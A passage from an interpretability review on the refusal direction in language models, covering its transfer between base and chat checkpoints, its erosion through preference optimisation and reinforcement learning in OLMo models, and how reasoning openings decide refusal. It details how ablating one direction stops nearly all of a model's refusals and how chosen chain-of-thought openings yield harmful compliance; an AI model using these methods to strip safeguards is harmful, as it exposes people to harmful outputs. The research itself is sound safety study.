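| Direction from | Tested in | Harmful prompts refused, before → after ablation | Harmless prompts refused, before → after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | Llama-3.1 base | 21% → 17% | 1% → 59% |
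| Tulu SFT | Tulu SFT | 99% → 79% | 1% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1 base | Tulu SFT | 99% → 99% | 1% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | Llama-3.1 Instruct | 98% → 1% | 0% → 100% |
| Tulu SFT | Llama-3.1 Instruct | 98% → 36% | 0% → 98% |
| Llama-3.1 base | Llama-3.1 Instruct | 98% → 95% | 0% → 8% |
| Qwen chat | Qwen chat | 85% → 4% | 3% → 68% |
| Qwen base | Qwen chat | 85% → 13% | 3% → 27% |
| Gemma chat | Gemma chat | 98% → 0% | 2% → 75% |
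| Gemma base | Gemma chat | 98% → 87% | 2% → 9% |
| Llama-2-13B base | Llama-2-13B base | 24% → 37% | 5% → 32% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | Llama-2-13B chat | 99% → 59% | 0% → 100% |
| Llama-2-13B base | Llama-2-13B chat | 99% → 99% | 0% → 1% |

The Llama-3.1 Instruct rows show the pattern most clearly. Ablating the model's own direction stops nearly all of its refusals, and ablating the base model's direction stops almost none. The orientations differ too. Du and colleagues computed one cosine for each pair of Llama-3.1 models, using vectors from layer 11 in all three, and found that the base direction has a very low cosine with both of the others. (This is one comparison per pair, so it doesn't show whether the directions are closer at other layers.)

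Qwen doesn't fit the pattern, because forward transfer mostly worked for ablation. Ablating the base direction lowered the chat model's refusal rate from 85% to 13%, a drop of 72 points, compared with 81 for the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues still count Qwen as another case of failed forward transfer, which is fair for addition, where the base direction produced far fewer refusals than the chat direction. However, phrase matching also counts a garbled answer as a non-refusal, and the study didn't add a safety classifier to catch such cases, as Arditi and colleagues had.

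Ablating the Llama-3.1 base model's own refusal direction changed its response to only about four prompts in 100, and doing the same in the Llama-2-13B base model raised its refusal rate. Adding these directions to their own models can produce refusals, but the models' existing refusals don't seem to depend on them. When ablating such a direction also fails to stop refusals in a chat model, it's hard to attribute the failure to chat training.

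Adding the base direction made Tulu refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 59% for the base model. Du and colleagues suggest that Tulu is more inclined to refuse in general, and that preference optimisation may have reduced this inclination in Meta's Instruct model. But the two chat models also had different developers and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference optimisation. Ablating Tulu's direction stopped only a fifth of Tulu's own refusals but nearly two thirds of the Instruct model's. The Instruct model evidently relies on something this direction captures, while Tulu presumably has other means of refusing as well. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that removing one category's direction in Gemma left most refusals in place.

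None of these experiments transfers a direction from chat to base. Du and colleagues rely on Kissane and colleagues for that half of the asymmetry, which was shown in Qwen and Gemma by both addition and ablation. The asymmetry in Llama-3.1-8B is therefore an extrapolation from other models.

### Truthfulness as a contrast

To find the truthfulness direction, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on false statements from the mean on true ones. The statements were simple, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and came from six datasets on subjects including cities, inventors and chemical symbols. For each dataset, they computed the direction from the other five.

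In the first test, a classifier built from the Llama-3.1 base model's direction sorted the Instruct model's activations into true and false about as accurately as one built from the Instruct model's own direction. Across the six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher. For Mistral, the range was from 0.2 points lower to 4.7 points higher.

The second test was steering. The models saw four worked examples and then had to label a new statement TRUE or FALSE. The researchers added the direction to make false statements seem true and subtracted it for the reverse. With $g$ as the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements, they scored the first of these as

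$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}}{1 - g_{\text{before}}}$$

A score of 1 means the model became certain that false statements were true, and 0 means no effect. On the city statements, the Llama-3.1 Instruct model scored 0.88 with its own direction and 0.90 with the base model's. The difference was at most 0.04 on any dataset, and at most 0.02 in Mistral. When the researchers tried strengths from 1 to 10 in Llama and kept the best one for each direction, the base and chat directions were still nearly equal. Llama-2-13B had one bad result, on a set of scientific facts, where the base model's classifier was 16 points less accurate than the chat model's own, although steering still transferred.

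Chat training therefore doesn't rearrange activations so thoroughly that every base-model direction stops working. That rules out the dullest explanation for the refusal result. But the truthfulness experiment was also easier in several respects:

- True and false statements about cities share a topic and nearly all their wording, so subtracting the means cancels most of what isn't about truth. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in harm.
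- The base and chat models saw the same plain-text prompts and the researchers used the same layer and token in both. In the refusal experiment, the prompts differed and so, in Llama, did the tokens.
- A base model can label statements TRUE or FALSE after four examples, so the behaviour under test exists in both models. Llama's base model refuses only about a fifth of harmful requests.

### How transfer could work in only one direction

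The asymmetry in transfer must come from something other than low cosine similarity between the chat and base directions. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a low value alone would make transfer equally poor both ways.

Mixing is one candidate. Suppose that an activation has two numbers, that the first one causes refusal in both models, and that the second only records the topic. Let harmless prompts average (0, 0) in both models, and let harmful ones average (1, 3) in the base model and (5, 1) in the chat model. The two directions have a cosine of 0.5. Tracking only the first number gives:

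| | Chat direction in the base model | Base direction in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the harmless average | 0 → 5 (harmful prompts have 1) | 0 → 1 (harmful prompts have 5) |
| Ablated from the harmful average | 1 → −0.5 | 5 → 4.2 |

The chat direction works in the base model on both tests, but the base direction fails in the chat model on both. Training strengthened a component that the base model already had rather than creating a new one. The direction estimated from the base model transfers badly because it mostly captures topic.

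Chat training could also have added a new component to the refusal signal, which only the chat model's later layers use. Say the second number is now this component, and harmful prompts average (2, 0) in the base model and (2, 4) in the chat model. Adding the chat direction gives the base model the full 2 that harmful prompts produce in it. Adding the base direction gives the chat model only 2 out of a total of 6, and ablating it leaves 4. This also produces an asymmetry, but it conflicts with one result. Ablating the chat direction in the base model leaves 1.6 of the original 2, so the base model should go on refusing, whereas Kissane and colleagues found that this ablation stopped nearly all refusals in the Qwen and Gemma base models. The explanation could still fit that result if the new component is small and the later layers give it a large weight.

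An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by removing the chat direction's overlap with the base direction and adding what remains to the base model. If the base estimate is merely mixed with topic, the remainder is (4.2, −1.4) and should still cause refusals. If chat training added a component, the remainder is (0, 4) and should have no effect.

Du and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry for factual knowledge. They copied activations from one model's run on a true statement into another model's run on a false one, to see whether the second model's answer would change. Copying from base to chat nearly always worked, while copying from chat to base often failed. They infer that chat models can still use the base model's representations of facts and have developed others that the base model can't use. If refusal had changed in the same way, transfer from chat to base would be expected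 to be the weaker direction. The parallel is loose, though, because replacing a whole activation is a much bigger intervention than adding one vector. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has. They studied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and propose that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning while their distribution changes. That is a general claim about fine-tuning, and refusal could be an exception.

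### Prompt format and token choice

In Llama-3.1, the selected base and chat directions come from different positions in the prompt, the fourth-last token in the base model and the last token in the Instruct model. The base model's prompt ends with a new line and the label "Assistant:", so its fourth-last token is at about the end of the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that in chat models, activations at the end of the instruction mainly reflect harmfulness, while those at the end of the template mainly reflect refusal. The low cosine similarity in Llama-3.1 could therefore be partly due to the angle between harmfulness and refusal, which might be just as wide within a single model. Extracting a direction from both positions in each model would settle this.

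Differences in token position or layer can't explain the results for Gemma or Qwen, where both vectors came from the last token and the same layer (23 in Gemma, 13 in Qwen). But the two models differed in how closely the base prompt matched the chat prompt. As in the 2024 experiments, only Qwen's base model got the chat template unchanged, and of the two, only Qwen's base direction transferred well under ablation. With two models, this is only suggestive. Qwen is also much smaller and probably saw instruction data in pretraining, which might have given its base model something closer to a chat model's refusal mechanism.

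Vector length may also explain the weak results under addition. A base model that separates harmful from harmless prompts less sharply will give a shorter refusal vector. The researchers added each vector at its original length, whereas Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength. But length cannot explain why ablation also failed in Gemma and all the Llama models, because ablation uses only the vector's direction.

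A low cosine similarity also doesn't show by itself that the mechanism changed. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones within which two vectors can point in different directions and still have the same effect on refusal. This might explain how Tulu's direction can work in Meta's model. The Llama base direction doesn't lie in such a cone, since it failed to stop refusals in the Instruct model.

Gemma provides the best evidence that chat training changed something. Its base direction stops refusals in the base model and comes from the same layer and token as the chat direction, yet it still leaves the chat model refusing 87% of harmful requests. For Llama-3.1, the base and chat directions come from different tokens, and the base direction has only a weak effect in the base model. These two facts are enough to explain much of the result.

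### Two accounts of the same two models

Kissane and colleagues concluded from Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 that chat training reinforces an existing refusal mechanism. Du and colleagues, whose experiments included the same two models, concluded that it changes the refusal direction. The two groups' measurements on Qwen and Gemma don't conflict, because Kissane and colleagues intervened in the base models and Du and colleagues in the chat models. Kissane and colleagues tested whether directions from either the base or the chat model control refusal in the base model. Du and colleagues tested whether base directions control refusal in the chat models, and whether the base and chat directions point the same way in Llama.

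For Qwen, the two sets of results together favour reinforcement, since each model's direction stops most refusals in the other. For Gemma, the chat direction stops the base model's refusals, but the base direction hardly affects the chat model's. A difference in margin alone might produce this, since removing half the signal could change a base model's answers and still leave a chat model well above the point where it refuses. Measuring the log-odds of refusal in Gemma's chat model, with and without the base direction ablated, would show whether ablation removes almost none of the signal or just too little to stop refusals.

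## OLMo checkpoints from pretraining through reinforcement learning

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen experiments compared models from the start and end of training because the developers kept the intermediate stages private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes every stage for its OLMo models, including the pretraining data and intermediate checkpoints. In OLMo-2-1B, a direction that controls refusal first appears after supervised fine-tuning and changes little during preference optimisation and RLVR. The models' behaviour is less stable. In OLMo 3 7B, harmful answers become rare after supervised fine-tuning and more common again after preference optimisation.

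### What intermediate checkpoints add

Du and colleagues found that the Llama-3.1 base direction fails in Meta's Instruct model, but any of the training stages in between could have caused this. Each OLMo checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so a difference between consecutive checkpoints comes from a single stage. Researchers can also restart from an earlier checkpoint, change one thing and rerun the rest of the training.

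Each training stage changes several things at once. Preference optimisation, for example, differs from supervised fine-tuning in its objective, prompts and number of updates, and always comes after it. The released checkpoints therefore show when something changed, but provide much less evidence about why.

### Five checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets compared five checkpoints of this 16-layer model: the base model, the checkpoints after SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR, and the final Instruct version. Using 60 harmful AdvBench prompts, Labunets computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer of each checkpoint and measured the refusal rate with and without ablation. WildGuard, a classifier that judges an answer's meaning rather than its wording, scored the refusals.

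The base model refused few of the prompts, and ablating its vector changed almost nothing. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all of them. Ablation stopped some of the SFT checkpoint's refusals and substantially more in the three later ones. Yet at every layer, the vectors from all four had high cosine similarity to the final model's vector and were similar in length. Only the base model's vector pointed in a different direction. The paper reports these cosines and effect sizes only in charts. In the Instruct model, vectors from layers 7 to 10 worked best, and vectors from earlier layers had almost no effect.

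The refusal direction's orientation changes once, between the base model and SFT, and RLVR doesn't noticeably change it. But OLMo-2-1B-Instruct doesn't write a long chain of thought, and training a model to do so might affect the direction differently.

The SFT checkpoint resists ablation better than its successors, although its direction is almost the same. Tulu 3 SFT resisted ablation similarly. Perhaps other factors also contribute to refusal just after SFT, and later training weakens them. In the toy model, where the log-odds of refusal are $wp - b$, these factors are part of the offset $b$, and weakening them raises $b$. If $wp$ is 4 and $b$ rises from −1.4 to 1.5, the refusal probability falls only from above 0.99 to 0.92, but the probability after ablation falls from 0.80 to 0.18. Refusal then depends more on the direction, even though the direction and its weight haven't changed.

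Labunets tested each direction on the same prompts used to compute it, whereas Arditi and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts. Reusing the prompts made ablation more likely to succeed, so the directions that worked might work less well on other prompts. The base direction failed even on the prompts used to compute it.

That failure is still weak evidence about what the base model contains, because there were hardly any refusals to remove. Kissane and colleagues adapted the prompt for their base model, but Labunets doesn't describe doing so. Labunets acknowledges that the result doesn't rule out some other refusal mechanism in the base model. Adding the SFT direction to the base model would have been a better test.

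### How refusal training could create one shared direction

Labunets also proposes an explanation of where the direction comes from, based on how refusals begin. Take one training example, a harmful prompt followed by a refusal whose first token is $r$. The loss on that token is $-\log p_r$, where $p_r$ is the probability the model gives it. The model computes its probabilities by comparing the last-layer activation $h$ with an output vector $w_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

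$$g = -w_r + \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Gradient descent pushes $h$ towards the refusal token's output vector and away from the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

For example, suppose "Sure" has the output vector (2, 0) and "I", as in "I can't help", has (0, 2). If a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "I" a probability of 0.1, the average output vector is (1.8, 0.2), so the push towards "I" is (−1.8, 1.8). On another prompt, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3, and the push would be (−1.4, 1.4), which is shorter but points the same way. If the refusal to the first prompt instead opens with "Unfortunately", whose output vector is (−2, 0) and whose probability is still about zero, the push becomes (−3.8, −0.2), about 48 degrees away from the others. Refusals therefore push the activations in more similar directions when they all open with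 the same word than when their openings vary.

Training changes the weights rather than the activations themselves. A small step of size $\eta$ on one example moves its activation by roughly

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} g$$

where $J$ describes how the activation responds to each weight. The factor $JJ^{\top}$ can turn the push as well as stretch it, so Labunets measured the movement directly by taking one tiny training step, recording the change in the activation, and restoring the weights.

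To measure how concentrated these movements are, Labunets uses the stable rank. Put one vector per example in the rows of a matrix $M$. The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the largest amount of it that lies along any single direction:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

If every row points the same way, the stable rank is 1. For a matrix that only records which token opens each refusal, the formula reduces to

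$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that open with token $k$. One opener gives 1, and four equally common openers give 4. But if one of the four begins 70% of the refusals, the stable rank is only 1.4, so adding a few rare openers to a dataset achieves very little.

The activations spread out less than the openers do, because every push also contains the term for the tokens that the model expected. In a test on the Instruct model, Labunets paired a fixed set of 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from between 1 and 16 openers. As the number of openers increased, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose and soon levelled off. In every setting, the gradients' stable rank roughly doubled as they were propagated back from layer 15 to layer 7. The actual movements of the activations, measured on other subsets of prompts, became slightly more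 concentrated over the same layers, with a stable rank on average 0.83 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15.

### How well the measurements support it

If the explanation is right, a training step towards a refusal should move activations along the refusal direction. It did, at least in the middle layers of the Instruct model. For the same prompts, steps towards random English words, or towards the harmful answers the model gave under ablation, moved activations the opposite way. But the match was partial. Across seven datasets, the main axis of the movements at layer 7 had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for about 31% of that direction's squared length.

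Labunets also compared how individual prompts vary around the average. In every dataset, the last-layer movements towards refusals matched the variation among harmful prompts better than the two controls did. At layer 7, where ablation works, the match was poorer and depended more on the choice of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal.

The stable ranks of the movements and the harmful activations were close, both around 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Labunets measured the harmful activations relative to the harmless average. If the harmful prompts all differ from the harmless ones by a large common amount, the stable rank will be close to 1 whether the difference comes from refusal training, topic or writing style.

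A larger problem is that these tests used the finished model. Its refusal direction already controls refusal, so a training step that makes refusal more likely should move activations along that direction wherever it came from. The measurements could look much the same even if pretraining had supplied the whole direction and SFT had only connected it to refusals. A fairer test of the direction's origin would take the training steps at the base checkpoint and compare them with the direction found after SFT.

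The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence, though for a narrower claim. Labunets trained copies of the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openers in equal numbers, and compared them when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. The copies with more openers had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation stopped fewer of their refusals. Over the course of training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openers and 37.5 with 16. (If those rates refer to the 40 training questions, the difference is seven questions.)

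The wording of refusals therefore affects how much of the behaviour a single direction controls. Agnihotri and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their safety-pretraining checkpoints. But Labunets started from a model that could already refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that wording creates the direction.

### What is left for pretraining to supply

The formula for the push doesn't include harm, so the push would be the same for a recipe request paired with a refusal. To refuse only harmful requests, the model has to tell them apart from harmless ones, and the 2024 experiments found that base models already do. The simplest account that combines these findings is that the model learns the distinction in pretraining and SFT connects it to refusal. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions at different tokens. Labunets measured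 at the last token before the answer, where refusal dominates, and could easily have missed what the base model represents earlier in the prompt.

Pretraining can push activations in the same way as SFT, because both use the same next-token loss. Training on many chatbot refusals that open with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" would give a base model many similar pushes. This might explain why Kissane and colleagues found that the LLaMA 1 base model refused without depending on any direction they could find. Text from before ChatGPT, in which people decline requests in many different ways, might produce refusals spread over many directions, while the stock phrases available when Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained would concentrate them in one. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could count these openers in OLMo's pretraining data, which is public.

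The results from OLMo-2-1B are evidence against a refusal direction that forms fully in pretraining and persists unchanged through later training. Pretraining could still supply part of that direction. Because OLMo-2-1B has only 1 billion parameters and hardly refuses before SFT, these results don't show what happens in larger models that already refuse at that stage.

### Twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B

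OLMo 3 splits into branches after pretraining. The Instruct branch produces an ordinary chat model and the Think branch produces a reasoning model. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Five other models, called RL-Zero, skip SFT and DPO and start reinforcement learning from the base model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often each of the twelve gives harmful answers. They used 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two public sets of harmful requests, with one answer per prompt. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each final answer was unsafe. The last column below shows how often SORRY-Bench's own judge, a smaller model, found that the answer fulfilled the request.

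| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |
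| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, code | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 55.7% | 59.3% | 89.0% |
| RL-Zero, mixed | 20.2% | 25.8% | 37.2% |

In both branches, SFT accounts for nearly all of the improvement. DPO then raises the rate of unsafe answers in both branches, on both benchmarks and with both judges. The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. It lowers the Think branch's rates, but in the Instruct branch the rate falls slightly on SORRY-Bench and rises slightly on AILuminate. When Latif and colleagues evaluated the same Instruct checkpoint twice with the same settings, they got 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, so changes of about one percentage point are weak evidence of a real effect.

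The measured rates depend heavily on the judge. One judge labels 3.9% of the final Instruct model's SORRY-Bench answers as unsafe, while the other labels 24.1% as fulfilling the request. Comparisons between checkpoints within one column are more reliable than any single figure.

The final Think model gives more unsafe answers than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.2 to 6.2) and 5.6 points on AILuminate (3.7 to 7.5). Latif and colleagues warn that the two branches differ in training data and objectives, so learning to reason may not be the cause of the gap. The gap is wider right after SFT (5.9 and 9.0 points) than in the final models, so its cause is present before reinforcement learning starts. The cause could be the reasoning traces in the Think branch's SFT data or a different amount of safety data.

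Writing a chain of thought could also explain part of the gap by itself. Users can switch thinking on and off in Qwen3 models without changing the weights, and Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers with thinking on at all four sizes they tested. The increases ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest, in the 8B model, was not quite statistically significant. The gap between the OLMo branches is within that range.

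### RL-Zero and the missing direction measurements

The RL-Zero models are the closest thing here to reasoning training on its own. Their unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench rises from the base model's 39.0% to 55.7% after training on general tasks, falls to 10.3% after training on instruction following, and stays near the base model's rate after training on mathematics. The effect of reinforcement learning on harmful answers evidently depends heavily on what is rewarded.

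An answer can be judged safe without being a refusal, because the judge also counts evasive or useless text as safe. A base model often produces such text, especially here, since Latif and colleagues gave it the bare prompt to continue but used chat templates for the later models. The general RL-Zero model may refuse less than the base model, or it may just answer better. Likewise, the low rate of unsafe answers after training on instruction following could reflect more refusals or less useful answers. Refusal rates for the same models would help distinguish these possibilities.

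The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), also gives safety scores for the SFT, DPO and final versions of both branches, and the developers tracked some of these scores during training. These scores again measure behaviour. Nobody seems to have published measurements of the refusal direction in OLMo 3 Think or RL-Zero. The nearest result is the finding in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* that post-training rotates OLMo 3 7B's moral subspace once and then leaves it unchanged, which resembles the single change Labunets found in the smaller model.

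RL-Zero would be a particularly useful case because it starts from a base model and gets no example refusals from SFT. If the gradient explanation is right, the refusal direction in the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics should be no more effective than in the base model. Repeating Labunets's ablations on the Think checkpoints would show whether the rise in unsafe answers at DPO comes with a weaker direction or with an unchanged one that has less influence.

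### Late pretraining text and the survival of refusal

To study what makes refusal fragile at the DPO stage, which the released checkpoints can't show, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) reran part of the training sequence in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, at about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. They then gave every copy the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preference data, with three random seeds.

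One copy of the model was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers, critiques and revisions. After SFT, the two copies refused at similar rates, averaging 89.5% for the web copy and 88.2% for the safety copy across three sets of harmful prompts, but their rates diverged after DPO.

| Refusals lost during DPO, in percentage points | Web text last | Safety text last |
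|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

A copy with no additional pretraining lost 37.8 points, so the extra web text alone helped a little. The researchers counted refusals by phrase matching, but the safety text's advantage was nearly the same when measured with WildGuard.

The preference data was about general helpfulness, yet DPO still removed about a third of the refusals. This supports the view that the rises in OLMo 3 are a side effect of preference optimisation, although the OLMo 3 developers used other data. The AdvBench row also bears on Labunets's results, because AdvBench prompts are easy to recognise as harmful and DPO reduces refusal of them far less than refusal of the others. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from a checkpoint at 4 trillion tokens, the web copy still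 refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts after DPO but only 70.9% of those in BeaverTails. A model can therefore refuse nearly all of Labunets's prompts at every stage and still have stopped refusing many other harmful prompts.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety copies, after SFT, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a program checking the answers. Both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy. On a second arithmetic task, it fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. RLVR on harmless problems therefore reduced refusal considerably in a model that already refused, even though the training didn't reward this. However, the model is very small, and the tasks don't involve the long chains of thought of a modern reasoning model.

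The safety text gave more protection when it came last. A copy trained on safety text and then filtered web text lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points on the three sets during DPO, while a copy trained in the reverse order lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8. The content of the text also mattered, but a copy trained on writing about AI values and conduct had no consistent advantage, even though that writing contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. Synthetic educational text unrelated to safety gave partial protection, and after DPO the copy trained on it had an overall refusal rate statistically indistinguishable from the safety copy's.

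This applies only partly to finished models. The advantage of the safety text was about 9 points at 49 billion tokens, when the added text made up 1% of all pretraining so far. It fell to 3 points at 504 billion tokens, less than the spread between seeds, and to about half a point at 4 trillion. A window of only 5 million tokens at the early checkpoint also had almost no effect, so the text's share of training seems to matter more than how early it comes. A repeat on Pythia-1B found a larger advantage of 14.8 points, but the two copies there were less evenly matched after SFT.

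The refusals that survive don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones especially well. The safety copy also refused more harmless borderline requests than the web copy, and WildGuard ratings showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' outputs were.

It isn't clear what the safety text changes inside the model. In a check with a single seed, DPO moved the weights of both copies by almost the same amount, and projections onto a refusal direction didn't cleanly separate them. One possibility, as with Gemma, is that the copies differ in their margin for refusing. Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so responses with refusal log-odds of 2 and 6 both count as refusals after SFT. If DPO lowers both by 3, only the first becomes an answer. Measuring the log-odds after SFT would test this and let developers spot a fragile model before training it further.

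## How much of a reasoning model's refusal the direction controls, and how much its written reasoning does

Unlike OLMo-2-1B, a reasoning model generates its answer from its own chain of thought as well as the prompt, so both the written reasoning and the activations at the end of the prompt can cause a refusal. Experiments on five open reasoning models suggest that both matter. Ablating a refusal direction stops most refusals in several of them, though less reliably than in chat models and with some loss of ability. A different chain of thought can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer without any intervention on the activations.

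### Splitting chance between the chain and the answer

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five public test sets. For their first experiment they added 500 more borderline requests, because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the original set. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each request, then five answers from each chain. The models chose their tokens partly at random, so the 25 answers to a request could differ.

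GPT-OSS-20B then scored every final answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the chain of thought. It used the rubric from StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets the average of its ratings for being specific and convincing, so a vague answer scores low too. Although GPT-OSS-20B was also one of the four models under test, its scores on 200 sample answers were close to those of the rubric's usual judge.

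Suppose a model writes two chains for the same request. The five answers after the first chain all score 0, and the five after the second all score 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across all ten answers but 0 within each chain, because the chain determines the outcome. If each chain had instead led to a mix of refusals and harmful answers, the standard deviation within a chain would have stayed near 0.5, and the outcome would have depended on how the answer happened to begin.

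Write $\mu_{ij}$ and $\sigma_{ij}$ for the mean and standard deviation of the five answers to request $i$ after chain $j$. The variance over all 25 answers is then

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j}\sigma_{ij}^2 + \mathrm{Var}_j(\mu_{ij})$$

The first term reflects chance in the answers, and the second mostly reflects chance in the chains. Averaged over all requests, the standard deviations were:

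| | Mean score | Standard deviation, same request | Standard deviation, same request and chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain halves the spread in the two distilled models, and in GPT-OSS-20B it leaves almost none.

The halving of the standard deviation within chains is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, if a request gets 24 refusals that score 0 and one harmful answer that scores 1, the standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.196. With five answers per chain, four chains have a standard deviation of 0 and the fifth has 0.4, so the average within a chain is 0.08. This is less than half the overall figure, but a single harmful answer can't show that the chain made any difference. Shuffling the 25 answers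 at random between the chains would give a fair baseline.

GPT-OSS's fall to a fifteenth is too steep for this to explain. For the distilled Llama, the better evidence comes from three contested requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues examined more closely, with ten answers for each chain of thought. Within each of the 15 chains, the ten answers scored nearly the same. Each request had some chains that led only to refusals and others that led almost only to harmful answers.

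All this concerns chance differences between runs of the same request, and some models have few of those. A request whose answers split evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. GPT-OSS's average standard deviation is 0.045, which is what you would get if 9% of its requests split evenly and each of the rest always had the same outcome. The same calculation gives 42% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. So for most requests to GPT-OSS, any chain of thought the model is likely to write leads to the same outcome, and in that sense the request already determines it.

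### Where in the chain the outcome settles

To find where in the chain of thought a contested request gets settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut the chain after each sentence, had the model write the rest and an answer ten times from each cut, and averaged the scores. A jump in the average from one cut to the next marks a sentence that changed the likely outcome.

For some requests to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the likelihood of refusal changed sharply at the first sentence of the reasoning. Two openings with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite outcomes, one to refusal and the other to compliance, whatever the model wrote afterwards. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average likelihood of refusal changed more gradually over the chain of thought.

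The researchers then supplied the opening sentences and let the distilled Llama continue 15 times from each. An appendix lists 23 openings for five requests, which they chose because their outcomes varied. Average scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. After 11 of these openings, all 15 answers had practically the same score. After five others, the average was between 0.32 and 0.60, and individual scores varied widely. The first sentence therefore often determines the outcome in this model, but by no means always.

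The same openings had similar effects in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The nine that averaged at least 0.60 in the Llama model averaged at least 0.88 in the Qwen model, and the ten that averaged at most 0.11 in the Llama model averaged at most 0.33 in the Qwen model. Both models were trained on text from R1 but started from different base models, so Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from that text. They didn't test R1 or openings taken from the Qwen model.

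Sensitivity to the opening may also predate distillation from R1. Language models generally continue a text in keeping with how it began, and a system prompt alone made Pythia refuse every harmful request. Giving the same openings to the Llama-3.1-8B base model would show how much of the effect existed before distillation.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation might also explain the contrast with GPT-OSS. A student trained to imitate finished reasoning may learn to write text that looks like deliberation but has little effect on its answer, whereas reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that helps produce a good answer. They acknowledge that the two models also differ in size. The contested requests shown for the distilled Llama are openly harmful, while those for GPT-OSS are borderline; GPT-OSS refuses openly harmful requests almost regardless of its chain of thought. Any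 model may simply take longer to decide whether to refuse a borderline request.

### Ablating a direction in four reasoning models

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting harmless prompts from harmful ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead subtracted answered requests from refused ones, drawing both groups from the same pool of harmful and borderline requests. This removes much of the difference in topic between the groups, although the refused requests were presumably more harmful on average.

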